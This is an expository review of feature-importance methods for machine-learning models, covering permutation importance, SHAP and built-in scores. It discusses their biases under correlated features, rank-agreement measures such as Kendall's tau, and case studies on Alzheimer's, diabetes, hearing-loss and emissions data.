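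### Correlated features

In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues generated a numerical outcome from 12 features over 500 runs. The first four features had correlations of 0.9 with one another, and the rest were independent. The first four had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0, and the next four had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, so each correlated feature had an independent counterpart with a coefficient of the same size.

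Ordinary permutation importance gave the correlated features far higher scores than their counterparts. Even the fourth feature, whose coefficient was zero, scored higher. A tree's first split is chosen by evaluating each feature separately, so a close substitute for an influential feature looks almost as good as the original. Shuffling then raises the scores further because it breaks a feature's link with the other features as well as with the outcome.

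Conditional shuffling, which moves values only between rows that are similar on the correlated features, gave nearly equal scores to the features with coefficients of 5 and −5. It still overrated the correlated features with small or zero coefficients, but by much less. The size of the error also depended on how many candidate features the forest compared at each split, a setting that analysts usually choose for accuracy.

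All of this takes the coefficients as the truth. Calculating the alternatives for the same design gives quite different answers (the last three rows are shares of the outcome's variance):

| Possible truth | First feature | Fourth feature | Fifth feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Variance explained alone | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Variance lost by dropping it | 0.02 | 0 | 0.13 |
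| Shapley share of variance explained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The fourth feature has no effect in the rule that generated the outcome, but on its own it predicts the outcome much better than the fifth feature, which has one of the largest coefficients.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) deals with this by scoring importance measures separately against all four truths, which it calls structural, marginal, conditional and Shapley importance. No single ranking could match all four in a case like the table above. The simulations have 10 or 50 features and 50 repetitions per scenario, and the formulas give the marginal, conditional and Shapley truths exactly.

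Researchers disagree about what should count as the right answer. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that Shapley values give most features some credit, which makes the list of important ones unmanageable. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* concludes from an extended simulation study that the extra credit permutation importance gives correlated features may be a bias or a benefit, depending on the application. In genetics, for example, a cluster of high-scoring neighbours can help to locate the variant that matters. In the same simulations, unscaled permutation importance showed no bias when no feature was related to the outcome.

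In *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, Debeer and Strobl (2020) use an adjustable threshold to move a feature's score towards either its overall importance or what it adds to the other features.

### Inputs the model never saw

*Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) traced much of the trouble with correlated features to extrapolation. (A later version, with Zhou as third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.) For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy as features, shuffling the pregnancy values makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men, who never appear in the training data.

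In their main experiment, the researchers generated a numerical outcome from ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and added very little noise. The first five features had coefficients of 1, and the other five had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. In each of 50 simulations, they fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression to 2,000 rows.

When all the features were independent, permutation importance put them in the right order for all three models. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the order was still right for the linear regression. For the forest and the network, however, those two ranked above the other features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The error therefore appeared only when features were correlated and the model was flexible.

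In a second version, the researchers varied the correlation and used between 100 and 5,000 rows. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, more data reduced the error, but the pair still ranked too high.

A smaller experiment trains a forest on data in which the outcome is x1 plus noise, and x2 has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. In nearly all the training rows, x1 and x2 are both low or both high. Shuffling x2 creates many rows in which one is high and the other is low, a region with almost no training rows.

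In the corner where x1 is high and x2 is low, each tree has to predict the average outcome of the training rows that fall in the same leaf. Those rows come from the high end of the diagonal in some trees and from the low end in others. The forest averages the trees, so its prediction there is too low, and x2 appears to matter. With neural networks, predictions in the corners instead vary widely from one trained network to the next, which raises the apparent importance of both features.

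Extrapolation doesn't fully explain why two equally useful features both score too high in the main experiment. Hooker and Mentch add that a correlated pair produces a strong joint signal, so the forest splits on those features more often.

They recommend conditional shuffling, or retraining the model after dropping or shuffling a feature. In simulations with 200 rows, four such measures ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation. But this agreement was predictable, because they proved that for a linear model all four measures estimate the same quantity, up to a factor of two.

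That quantity also departs from the coefficients, but in the opposite direction, because it leaves out what correlated features share. A coefficient of 1 on either feature in the correlated pair gives about the same score as a coefficient of 0.45 on an independent feature, so the pair should rank below the feature with a coefficient of 0.5. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) reports that correlation lowers drop-and-refit scores in the same way in 100 simulations with a correlation of 0.8.

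In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues argue that extrapolation errors appear in all non-trivial importance measures, and they propose three replacements. One of those colleagues, Cynthia Rudin, developed whole-model shuffling with Fisher and Dominici.

### When two scores err alike

Marginal Shapley values share this weakness, and much of their calculation uses mixed rows. For any two features, half of all coalitions contain exactly one of them, so the other's value comes from an unrelated row.

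A counterexample from Ewald and colleagues makes the consequence easy to see. Let x1 follow a standard bell curve, let x2 be an exact copy, and let the outcome be unrelated to both, with variance 1. The model predicts x1 − x2, which is zero for every row that can occur. With squared error as the loss, the scores are:

| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
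| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0 | 0 |

The built-in score, marginal SHAP and permutation importance all rate the two features as equally important, although the features carry no information about the outcome and never change a prediction for a real case. This agreement does not confirm that the features matter, because all three methods respond to a formula in which the features' contributions cancel on real data. The scores describe only what happens to the prediction when the two features are given mismatched values.

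Something similar happened in Ewald and colleagues' simulation, although nobody built it into the model. They generated 10,000 rows with five features and trained on 70% of the rows. The outcome was x4 + x5 + x4·x5 plus a little noise. The feature x3 was strongly correlated with x4, while x1 and x2 were nearly identical to each other and unrelated to the outcome. A linear model with interactions explained 99.7% of the variance in the test rows, but it included the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2.

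On real rows that term is almost zero. After x1 is shuffled, the term alone adds about 0.26 to the mean squared error, which was only 0.01 before. Permutation importance therefore made x1 and x2 look relevant. This inflation was small compared with the score of x5, which should be about 4, so it affected which features seemed to matter but did not change which ranked highest. A marginal version of SAGE, which measured how much each feature improved predictions when it was the only one known, gave x1 and x2 negative scores. Mean absolute SHAP discards signs, so it would not provide that warning.

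The random forest didn't have this problem. Its permutation importance picked out x4 and x5 but missed x3, presumably because the forest relied mainly on x4. Missing x3 is a mistake only if the right answer is the set of features that carry information on their own, rather than the set the forest uses. Models trained on one feature at a time identified all three informative features.

Even the stated truth in a simulation needs checking. Ewald and colleagues list x5 as the only feature that adds information when all the others are known, but x4 does too, because the outcome depends on it directly and x3 is an imperfect substitute. Dropping x4 would raise the lowest achievable squared error from 0.01 to about 0.03, compared with about 2 for dropping x5. x4's contribution would therefore be invisible on a chart scaled to the top feature.

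### From a simulated rule to a real model

Loecher's comparison is unusual because it scores SHAP, permutation and impurity importance against the same known answer. Ewald and colleagues noted in 2024 that no extensive benchmarks of feature importance methods existed, and that the correct importance values can be debatable even in a simulation.

*Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) tested explanations of single cases by checking whether the ten highest-scoring interactions for a test case included every true one. In the settings with 1,000 rows and a single interaction of two or three features, TreeSHAP succeeded in 0.1% to 3% of simulations, against nearly 100% for two other measures. This is strong evidence against using TreeSHAP to find the interactions in the rule that generated the data. It doesn't show how well TreeSHAP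 ranks single features or describes the forest.

When an importance score is wrong in a simulation, the cause may be the model rather than the scoring method. Hooker and Mentch checked this by computing importances for linear models, which have the same form as the rule that generated their data. Correlated features were no longer overrated, so the overrating came from what the random forest and the neural network had learned. An analyst with a finished model and real data can't make this comparison, because the rule that generated the data is unknown.

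The dependence in these experiments is also simpler than in most real tables. One pair or one block of features has a fixed correlation, and everything else is independent. Hooker and Mentch could calculate exactly how one feature varies given the others, which they say is very rarely possible in practice, so their results for conditional shuffling are a best case. A hospital's table might contain blood tests that doctors order only for certain patients, and diagnoses that rule one another out. Any estimate of which combinations are plausible in such a table will have errors. Hooker and Mentch also kept the noise low to make the effect easier to see, so the size of their errors shouldn't be assumed to apply to other data.

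In one method described by Ewald and colleagues, the analyst keeps the real features, shuffles the labels, retrains the model, computes the importances, and repeats this many times. This preserves the dependence between the features, and the right answer is known because no feature can be informative about shuffled labels. The analyst can compare a feature's original score with the scores it gets by chance, which reveals the advantage that features with many categories have. The method doesn't give a correct ranking of the features that score above chance.

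## How agreement between two rankings is measured

When the correct feature ranking is unknown, analysts compare rankings with one another, but two rankings can look similar by one measure and unrelated by another. An agreement value of 0.9 can also mean very different things depending on how many features there are, how many the model uses and how noisy the importance scores are.

Suppose two methods explain one patient's predicted risk, and we rank the features by the size of their attributions, ignoring signs:

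| Feature | Method A | Method B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1 | 2 |
| Glucose | 0.25 | 0.28 | 2 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | 0.10 | 0.06 | 3 | 4 |
| Weight | −0.08 | 0.05 | 4 | 5 |
| Smoking | 0.07 | 0.09 | 5 | 3 |
| Height | 0.01 | 0.02 | 6 | 6 |

Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of features. If C pairs have the same order in both rankings and D pairs have opposite orders, then for n features without ties:

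τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Six features make 15 pairs. The two methods rank 12 pairs in the same order and 3 in the opposite order, so tau is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, instead reports the share of pairs ranked in the same order, because it is easier to interpret. In this example, that share is 80%.

Spearman's rho uses the difference d between a feature's two ranks:

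ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The squared differences in the example add up to 8, so rho is 0.77. Because the differences are squared, one feature that moves four places lowers rho more than four features that move one place each. Both coefficients are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Top-k overlap compares only the first k features in each ranking. The two top-three lists share age and glucose, so their overlap is two thirds. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list, which gives 2/4, or 0.5.

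Rank-biased overlap averages the shared fraction over every list length, giving each length p times the weight of the one before, so the shortest lists count most. In the example, the fractions for lengths one to six are 0, 1, 0.67, 0.75, 1 and 1. With p = 1 − 1/n, as Hwang and colleagues set it, the result is 0.77. If two rankings of six features differed only in the order of the first two, rank-biased overlap would be 0.83, and if they differed only in the order of the last two, it would be 0.98. Tau would be 0.87 in both cases.

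Sign agreement is the share of top-k features that appear in both lists with the same sign. The top-five lists contain the same features, but the feature weight has opposite signs in the two lists, so sign agreement is 4/5, or 0.8. This measure can't compare mean absolute SHAP values, which have no sign, with permutation importance.

### What data scientists count as disagreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) bases its measures on interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. When asked what counts as disagreement, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned different signs, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between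 particular features, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought attribution values could not be compared directly between methods.

The six measures that came out of the interviews give very different results for the example patient:

| Measure | What it is | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top five in both lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 0.8 |
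| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's rho for a chosen set, here all six | 0.77 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in that set ordered alike | 0.8 |

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods for explaining single predictions: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on a neural network's gradients. They didn't include permutation or built-in importance. They tested the methods on news articles, images and two tables. One table, COMPAS, used seven features to describe 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the other table, which had 20 features about loan applicants, and stronger still on the news articles.

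On COMPAS, feature agreement for the top five tended to be higher than rank agreement, but chance alone would produce that pattern. COMPAS has seven features, so any two lists of five share at least three. Random lists have an average feature agreement of 71% and an average rank agreement of 14%.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases, but this isn't an estimate of how often methods disagree, because the pairs were chosen to cover various levels of agreement. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. They often preferred a method because of its theory or publication date, because its explanation matched their intuition, or because they believed that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

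Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about resolving disagreements between explanations at work described arbitrary rules of thumb or no method. That figure comes from only 14 people, those who said they encountered such disagreements.

### Chance and unused features

If two rankings of n features are unrelated and have no ties, tau averages zero, with a standard deviation of:

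√[ 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) ]

When rankings are random, Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of 0.35 for six features, 0.22 for twelve and 0.10 for 47. The example's tau of 0.6 is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Of the 720 possible orders of six features, 49 agree with method A at least that well, so a random ranking would reach a tau of 0.6 or more about 7% of the time.

A small p-value for tau is also weak evidence of close agreement. It mostly rules out the possibility that the two scores are unrelated, which was already very unlikely if they were computed from the same model and the same rows.

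Features that the model never uses raise the bar further. Marginal SHAP, permutation importance and built-in importance all give such features a score of zero, so they tie at the bottom of every ranking. The usual correction for ties, tau-b, is:

τ_b = (C − D) / √[ (C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂) ]

Here T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and T₂ is the number tied only in the second. Pairs tied in both are excluded, but a pair with one used and one unused feature still counts as agreement.

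Suppose the patient's table has six more features that the model ignores. They add 36 pairs that both methods order alike, so tau-b rises from 0.6 to 45/51, or 0.88, although the methods agree no better about the six features the model uses. Even if those six were in random order, tau-b would average 0.71. Leaving out features that both methods score at zero avoids this inflation.

Rank-biased overlap also needs a rule for ties. With the original measure, analysts had to break ties at random or by an arbitrary criterion. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi, 2024) describes three variants and finds that their values may differ substantially from those of the original.

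### The long tail

Most tables have a few influential features and many weak ones, but tau and rho weight every position equally. With 47 features, reversing the top five gives a rho of 0.998 and a tau of 0.98, yet the two rankings have different top features and share only one of their top three.

Rank-biased overlap is only a partial solution, because its value depends on p. For the same two rankings, it is 0.74 with p = 0.9 and 0.94 with Hwang and colleagues' setting, which spreads the weight more evenly as the number of features grows.

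Conversely, *MCIR* (2026), which proposes a method for correlated features, notes that high top-k agreement can coexist with low agreement over the whole ranking. If two rankings of 47 features have the same top five in the same order and the other 42 in random order, their tau averages 0.20. Low overall agreement may not matter to a reader who wants a shortlist. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) measures only top-k stability because researchers usually care most about the leading features.

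Exact overlap also counts a disagreement when one method picks systolic blood pressure and another picks diastolic, even if the analyst regards these correlated features as interchangeable. *MCIR* reports overlap between groups of correlated features alongside the exact figure.

### How well a method agrees with itself

Methods like Kernel SHAP give results that vary from run to run, which also affects how we should read their agreement with anything else. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation while studying a common data-preparation step, replacing exact ages with age bands. Patel trained a random forest to predict high incomes from 12 features in census data, then kept the forest fixed and replaced each age with the midpoint of its band. The six versions used three, five or ten bands, with either equal widths or roughly equal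 numbers of people. For each version, Patel explained the same 120 predictions using Kernel SHAP and LIME, and repeated both with different random seeds.

| Median Spearman correlation | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ages against age bands | 0.979 to 1.000 | 0.986 to 1.000 |
| Two runs with exact ages | 0.997 | 0.944 |

With 12 features, swapping two neighbours lowers rho from 1 to 0.993, so 0.986 corresponds to two such swaps. A rho of 0.944 requires a sum of squared rank differences four times as large. Rerunning LIME on unchanged data therefore changed its rankings more than banding the ages did.

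The result shows that banding ages has a small effect compared with LIME's run-to-run variation. It does not show that banding has no effect or that it makes LIME more stable. Patel points out that the comparisons between exact and banded ages used the same random seed, so the two sides shared much of the sampling noise, whereas the reruns used different seeds.

Low agreement between SHAP and permutation importance may be mostly noise if either ranking changes a lot between runs, but it needs another explanation if each method reproduces its own ranking almost perfectly. Sharing random draws between the methods, such as using the same background rows, can also make them agree more than they would in independent runs.

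Patel's rankings barely changed, and the median top-three overlap was perfect in every version. But the rankings alone do not show how much the attributions for age changed. Under Kernel SHAP, the median change in these attributions was 2.4 to 59 times the change between reruns, although the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people.

Hwang and colleagues found the reverse when they reran SHAP on a fixed model. They compared the disagreement between runs with reference levels from randomised models. For rankings, the reference model generates noisy copies of a single order, and for attributions, it divides a fixed total among the features at random. The distance between attributions almost never exceeded its reference level. But for one type of neural network, the disagreement between top-three lists exceeded its reference level in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset.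 Whether a study finds this pattern or the reverse depends partly on how close together the features' scores are.

### When a comparison is well posed

A disagreement between two rankings is hard to interpret if the analyst computed them under different conditions. At least five conditions should match:

| Condition | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Model | SHAP for an ensemble, built-in importance for one of its parts |
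| Output | SHAP for log-odds, permutation importance for accuracy |
| Rows | Built-in importance from training rows, permutation importance from held-out rows |
| Feature grouping | One score for occupation, or a separate score for each occupation |
| Treatment of unknown features | Marginal SHAP, conditional permutation importance |

Patel's forest received 106 columns because each category needed its own yes-or-no column. Scoring those columns separately would have split occupation into 15 features, so Patel scored the original 12 features.

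Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things that a study should report about its attributions:

1. The model and the output being explained.
2. What counts as a feature, and whether the scores are grouped, signed or rescaled.
3. The baseline or background data.
4. The value function, or the rule for altering features.
5. The sampling design, or the path for methods that follow one.
6. Which axioms the method satisfies.
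7. The approximation budget, random seeds and uncertainty.
8. A sanity check, such as whether the attributions change when the model's parameters are randomised.
9. A measure of faithfulness to the model and a measure of stability.
10. Known weaknesses that apply, such as correlated features.

This can be short. In one example, a credit model explained with TreeSHAP, the main entries are the output (probability of default), the features (14 columns), the background (1,000 training rows), and a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

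When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking the output and feature grouping first, then the value function and baseline, then each method's approximation error against a longer run. A study should report that the methods themselves disagree only if all of these match. They add that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

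That principle is too strict for comparing SHAP with permutation importance. Two methods that share every choice often estimate the same quantity, so their disagreement would mostly reflect estimation error. A difference in definitions can be useful if the analyst understands it. In the earlier coin-toss example, the disagreement between SHAP and permutation importance correctly showed that the model used a feature that didn't help it predict.

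A comparison of two rankings also needs matching conditions, such as the same model. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), a study of teams of language models, checks its SHAP findings by comparing four other ways of ranking features: random forest importance, logistic regression coefficients, a chi-square test and mutual information. One feature, whether the base model's final answer was correct, came first in three of them and third in the other. This is reasonable evidence that the feature is related to the label, but weak evidence about the model that SHAP explained, because the chi-square test and mutual information don't use a model.

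### Agreement as a test of quality

In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues argued against using agreement to judge explanation methods. Jain and Wallace had questioned in 2019 whether attention weights, which describe how a language model combines information from different words, count as explanations, partly because the weights correlated weakly with other importance scores. After their paper, other researchers began to present higher agreement with established methods as evidence of a better explanation.

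Neely and colleagues compared LIME, two gradient-based methods and the Shapley versions of those two on five text datasets. The average tau was 0.27, excluding pairs of a method and its own Shapley version. It was 0.43 for an older type of neural network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer.

Neely and colleagues concluded that, without a known right answer, a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. They rejected the premise that agreement measures quality, which would imply that at most one of the five methods could be close to right about DistilBERT. They saw no reason to treat any one method as the standard for judging the others, and they argued that several rankings may be equally faithful, because a ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour. For example, if two words together create a contradiction, neither should obviously rank first.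 They recommended testing each method directly.

High agreement has the same limitation. In the earlier model that predicts x1 − x2 for two identical features, three scores all assigned importance to both features, though neither ever affected a prediction on real data.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) gave the most direct reply in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, arguing that the low figures came partly from the choice of coefficient. In their example, two methods explain why a model rates "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" as positive. Both give "great" by far the highest score and the other six words tiny scores, but the two methods rank those six words in opposite orders. Tau is −0.43, but Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99. For the patient at the start of this section, tau is 0.6 and the Pearson correlation between the sizes of the attributions is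 0.96.

This is a good objection to using tau when most scores are close to zero. But Jukić and colleagues also treat the higher Pearson values in their experiments as better estimates of agreement, even though the two coefficients have different scales. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.31 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.47. On one of their datasets, two methods had a tau of 0.31 and a Pearson correlation of 0.45, so the higher Pearson value doesn't indicate closer agreement. Pearson's correlation can also depend almost entirely on one large score. In their example, it would be −1 without "great".

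They also claim that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a decision, so disagreement means that at least one method is unfaithful. That holds only once people agree on a definition of importance. In the two-feature classifier, x2 correctly gets no credit for the label at one threshold and as much credit as x1 at another.

Jukić and colleagues retrained the networks with two existing techniques for making attention weights more faithful, and agreement between the other explanation methods usually rose. On one dataset, the average tau increased from 0.37 to 0.77. Agreement may therefore reflect how easy a model is to explain, even if it can't show which explanation is best. They recommend using agreement alongside other tests, since every test has drawbacks.

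Later work supports them on that last point. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations differently. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines two popular tests that delete or insert features in order of importance, and shows that their results depend heavily on what replaces a deleted feature. An analyst who follows Neely and colleagues' advice still has to choose a test.

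Agreement between rankings is a poor substitute for testing them against measured effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored features inside a neural network using SHAP and two other methods, then intervened on those features to measure their effects. In one part of the network, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but poorly matched the measured effects.

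Developers can also train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes. High agreement about such a model is partly a result of its training, so it isn't independent evidence that the explanations are right.

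## Comparisons on real data

People with mild cognitive impairment have memory or thinking problems that don't yet disrupt daily life. Some later develop Alzheimer's disease, while others stay stable for years. Bloch and Friedrich (2022), in *Machine Learning Workflow to Explain Black-box Models for Early Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, trained six classifiers to tell the two groups apart. They ranked each classifier's features by mean absolute SHAP value, by permutation importance and, where one existed, by built-in ("natural") importance. Each classifier's scores describe the same fitted model, so any disagreement between them comes from the scoring methods.

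### Predicting who will develop Alzheimer's disease

The rankings cover 747 patients, 719 from the North American study ADNI and 28 from the Australian study AIBL. The researchers trained the classifiers on 80% of the ADNI patients (about 575) and kept the other 144 for testing.

Each patient had 161 features. Most were volumes of brain regions measured from scans, recorded as the sum, difference, and ratio of the left and right sides. The rest included age, sex, years of education, three cognitive test scores, and the number of copies of ApoE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

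To reduce correlation between features, Bloch and Friedrich selected a subset of the scan features by forward selection, which starts with no features, repeatedly adds the one that most improves accuracy on a validation set, and stops when no addition helps. This left between one and six scan features, depending on the classifier. Each classifier also used the seven other features, for a total of 8 to 13.

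The classifiers were correct for 65% to 75% of the ADNI test patients, compared with 56% for guessing "stable" every time. A decision tree that used only three features reached 74.3%, slightly more than the random forest's 71.5%. Many of the features in the larger models therefore probably added little accuracy, so ranking them means ordering many small importance values.

The researchers computed SHAP values for all six classifiers with Kernel SHAP, using the whole training set as background. Covering every coalition of the forest's 12 features would take about 2.4 million model outputs per patient. The forest's SHAP values took almost 10 hours on a supercomputer, compared with 54 minutes for its permutation importance. For the other classifiers, SHAP took between 7 and 23 times as long as permutation. TreeSHAP would have been much faster for the forest and the boosted trees.

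### How well the scores agreed

| Classifier | Features | Scores compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 12 | SHAP and permutation | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 12 | Built-in and permutation | 0.45 |
| Random forest | 12 | SHAP and built-in | 0.35 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 13 | SHAP and built-in | 0.82 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 13 | SHAP and permutation | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | 10 | SHAP and built-in (log-odds) | 0.96 |
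| Logistic regression | 10 | SHAP and permutation | 0.73 |
| Support vector machine, polynomial | 11 | SHAP and permutation | 0.67 |
| Support vector machine, radial | 11 | SHAP and permutation | 0.53 |
| Decision tree | 8 | SHAP and permutation | 1.00 |
| Decision tree | 8 | SHAP and built-in | 0.89 |

The abstract describes these correlations as "moderate to strong", and the conclusion calls them high for all models. Neither description fits the forest's correlation of 0.35, which the results section calls weak. At that correlation, SHAP and built-in importance order about two thirds of the feature pairs the same way, compared with an average of half for unrelated rankings.

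The standard deviation of tau between random rankings falls from 0.29 for 8 features to 0.21 for 13. Two unrelated rankings would reach a tau of 0.35 about 6% of the time with 12 features, and 0.41 about 3% of the time with 13. The other values for these two models, and those for the logistic regression and support vector machines, are less likely to arise by chance, but this shows only that the scores are related.

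The decision tree's perfect score is the least impressive figure in the table, because the tree used only three of its eight features (a memory test, the ApoE ε4 count and one brain volume). The rankings being compared could differ only in the order of these three, so tau-b could not have fallen below 0.67, and a random order would give a perfect score one time in six. The tree's other score, 0.89, is what tau-b gives when one pair of these features is reversed.

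Logistic regression had a tau of 0.96, meaning one of the 45 pairs was in the opposite order. This is also unsurprising, given the algebra for linear models with standardised inputs.

For the remaining two models, SHAP agreed with permutation importance in the forest but with the built-in score in the boosted trees. In each model, the third measure differed from the other two. An analyst who generalized from either model would have been wrong about which measures agree in the other.

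Part of the explanation may be that the models were trained on 575 of the 747 patients. The forest's tuned settings allowed a leaf to hold a single patient, and such forests usually classify nearly all their training cases correctly, regardless of their accuracy on new ones. Memorising training cases raises both permutation importance and SHAP on those cases. The boosted trees could memorise less because their settings required at least 20 patients in each leaf. If this explanation is right, computing both scores on only the 172 patients left out of training would lower the forest's 0.82.

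The forest's built-in score may also reflect the bias of impurity importance towards features with many distinct values. The features included five brain volumes, which take a different value for almost every patient, and the ApoE ε4 count, which can only be 0, 1 or 2. SHAP ranked the count fourth. Bloch and Friedrich did not test whether this bias caused the disagreement.

They also report a perfect correlation between the SHAP rankings of the forest and the boosted trees, but they computed tau only on the seven features that both models had. Forward selection had given the models no scan features in common, so the correlation leaves out the combined volume of the amygdalae, which was the forest's most important feature. A doctor could therefore still get different answers from the two models about which features matter most.

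### All 161 features in 79 groups

Bloch and Friedrich then tried to handle correlation by grouping features. They trained the classifiers on all 161 features and clustered the features by rank correlation into 79 groups. One group held four neighbouring brain regions, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, and another held two scores from the same memory test. For both SHAP and permutation importance, they changed all the features in a group together and gave the group a single score.

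| Classifier | SHAP and permutation, selected features | SHAP and permutation, 79 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Support vector machine, polynomial | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Support vector machine, radial | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Decision tree | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Agreement fell for the forest and the two support vector machines, rose for the boosted trees and hardly changed for the other two models, though Bloch and Friedrich summarise this as weaker agreement than before. The tree's tau-b of 1.00 is probably even weaker evidence of agreement than it was the first time. If the tree used three of the 79 groups, for example, its tau-b could not have been below 0.97.

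The drops cannot be attributed to the grouping, because the researchers also refitted every model on a much longer list of features, retuned the settings, and computed the group scores with different software. The rankings also had 79 entries instead of about a dozen, and 49 of the groups each contained the left-right difference and ratio for one brain region. Many of these asymmetry measures probably had scores close to zero, so small errors could change their order. Isolating the effect of grouping would require scoring the same 161-feature model with and without groups.

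Agreement at the top of the rankings did not follow tau. The radial support vector machine's tau of 0.07 is within one standard deviation of the zero expected for unrelated rankings of 79 entries, so its two rankings look unrelated overall, yet both put the pair of memory scores first. The forest and the boosted trees had much higher taus, but for both models permutation importance put the memory scores first, while SHAP put the group with the hippocampus and amygdala first and the memory scores third. A clinic using the forest to decide whether to rely on the brain scan or the memory test would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which ranking it used.

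### Leaders and stragglers in other datasets

Xu, Schell-Majoor and Kollmeier (2025), in *Standard audiogram classification from loudness scaling data*, used 12 measures of how loud people find various sounds to predict which of six standard patterns of hearing loss each person had. The best classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.48 on test data, where guessing would get about 0.17. The SHAP and permutation importance rankings had the same two features at the top, in opposite order, and differed in the middle.

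Xu and colleagues also computed permutation importance on both training and test rows, which is relevant to the concern about Bloch and Friedrich's patients. All 12 features had median scores above zero on the training rows, but six had median scores below zero on the test rows. One feature ranked tenth on the training rows and last on the test rows. When half the features have no measurable value, their ranking can closely match another only by chance.

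The same problem affects *A global machine learning framework for classifying national CO2 emission levels* (2026), which reports permutation importance and SHAP for eight economic and political features. Permutation importance was clearly above zero for three of them: government effectiveness, urban population growth, and environmental tax revenue. The other five were close to zero for both the forest and the boosted trees, even after 30 shuffles each. Kendall's tau would compare 28 pairs of features, and in 10 of those pairs both features have permutation importance close to zero.

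The text names government effectiveness as the most important feature for both models, but the forest's figure for urban growth is higher, at 0.101 compared with 0.081 for government effectiveness.

Built-in importance can also agree with permutation importance. *Functional activity level reported by an informant is an early predictor* used a forest classifier to detect early Alzheimer's disease. Permutation importance ranked a word-learning test, a questionnaire about daily activities and the volume of the hippocampus highest, and the built-in ranking was similar. The researchers had grouped correlated test scores before shuffling them, which may have helped the two rankings agree.

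A much larger study found no such agreement on the most important features. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) combined 353,680 records to predict diabetes from 12 features. The Spearman correlation between SHAP and permutation importance was −0.46. High blood pressure ranked first by SHAP and last by permutation importance.

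Kishore and Navaneethan attribute this to overlap between features, since the data have separate columns for high blood pressure and hypertension. This is reasonable, but the records also came from two sources that collected different things, and the researchers filled the missing columns with median values. Some features may therefore reveal a record's source to the model, and it's hard to say how that would affect either score.

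The exact correlations are also unreliable. With 12 features, a correlation of −0.46 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, as the abstract notes. The introduction gives 0.11 as the highest correlation between any two of the methods tested, while the abstract gives 0.24 for SHAP and LIME. The abstract's p-value for that 0.24 is 0.74, but a correlation of that size across 12 features has a p-value of about 0.45. The swing from first place to last still shows that the two scores can disagree badly.

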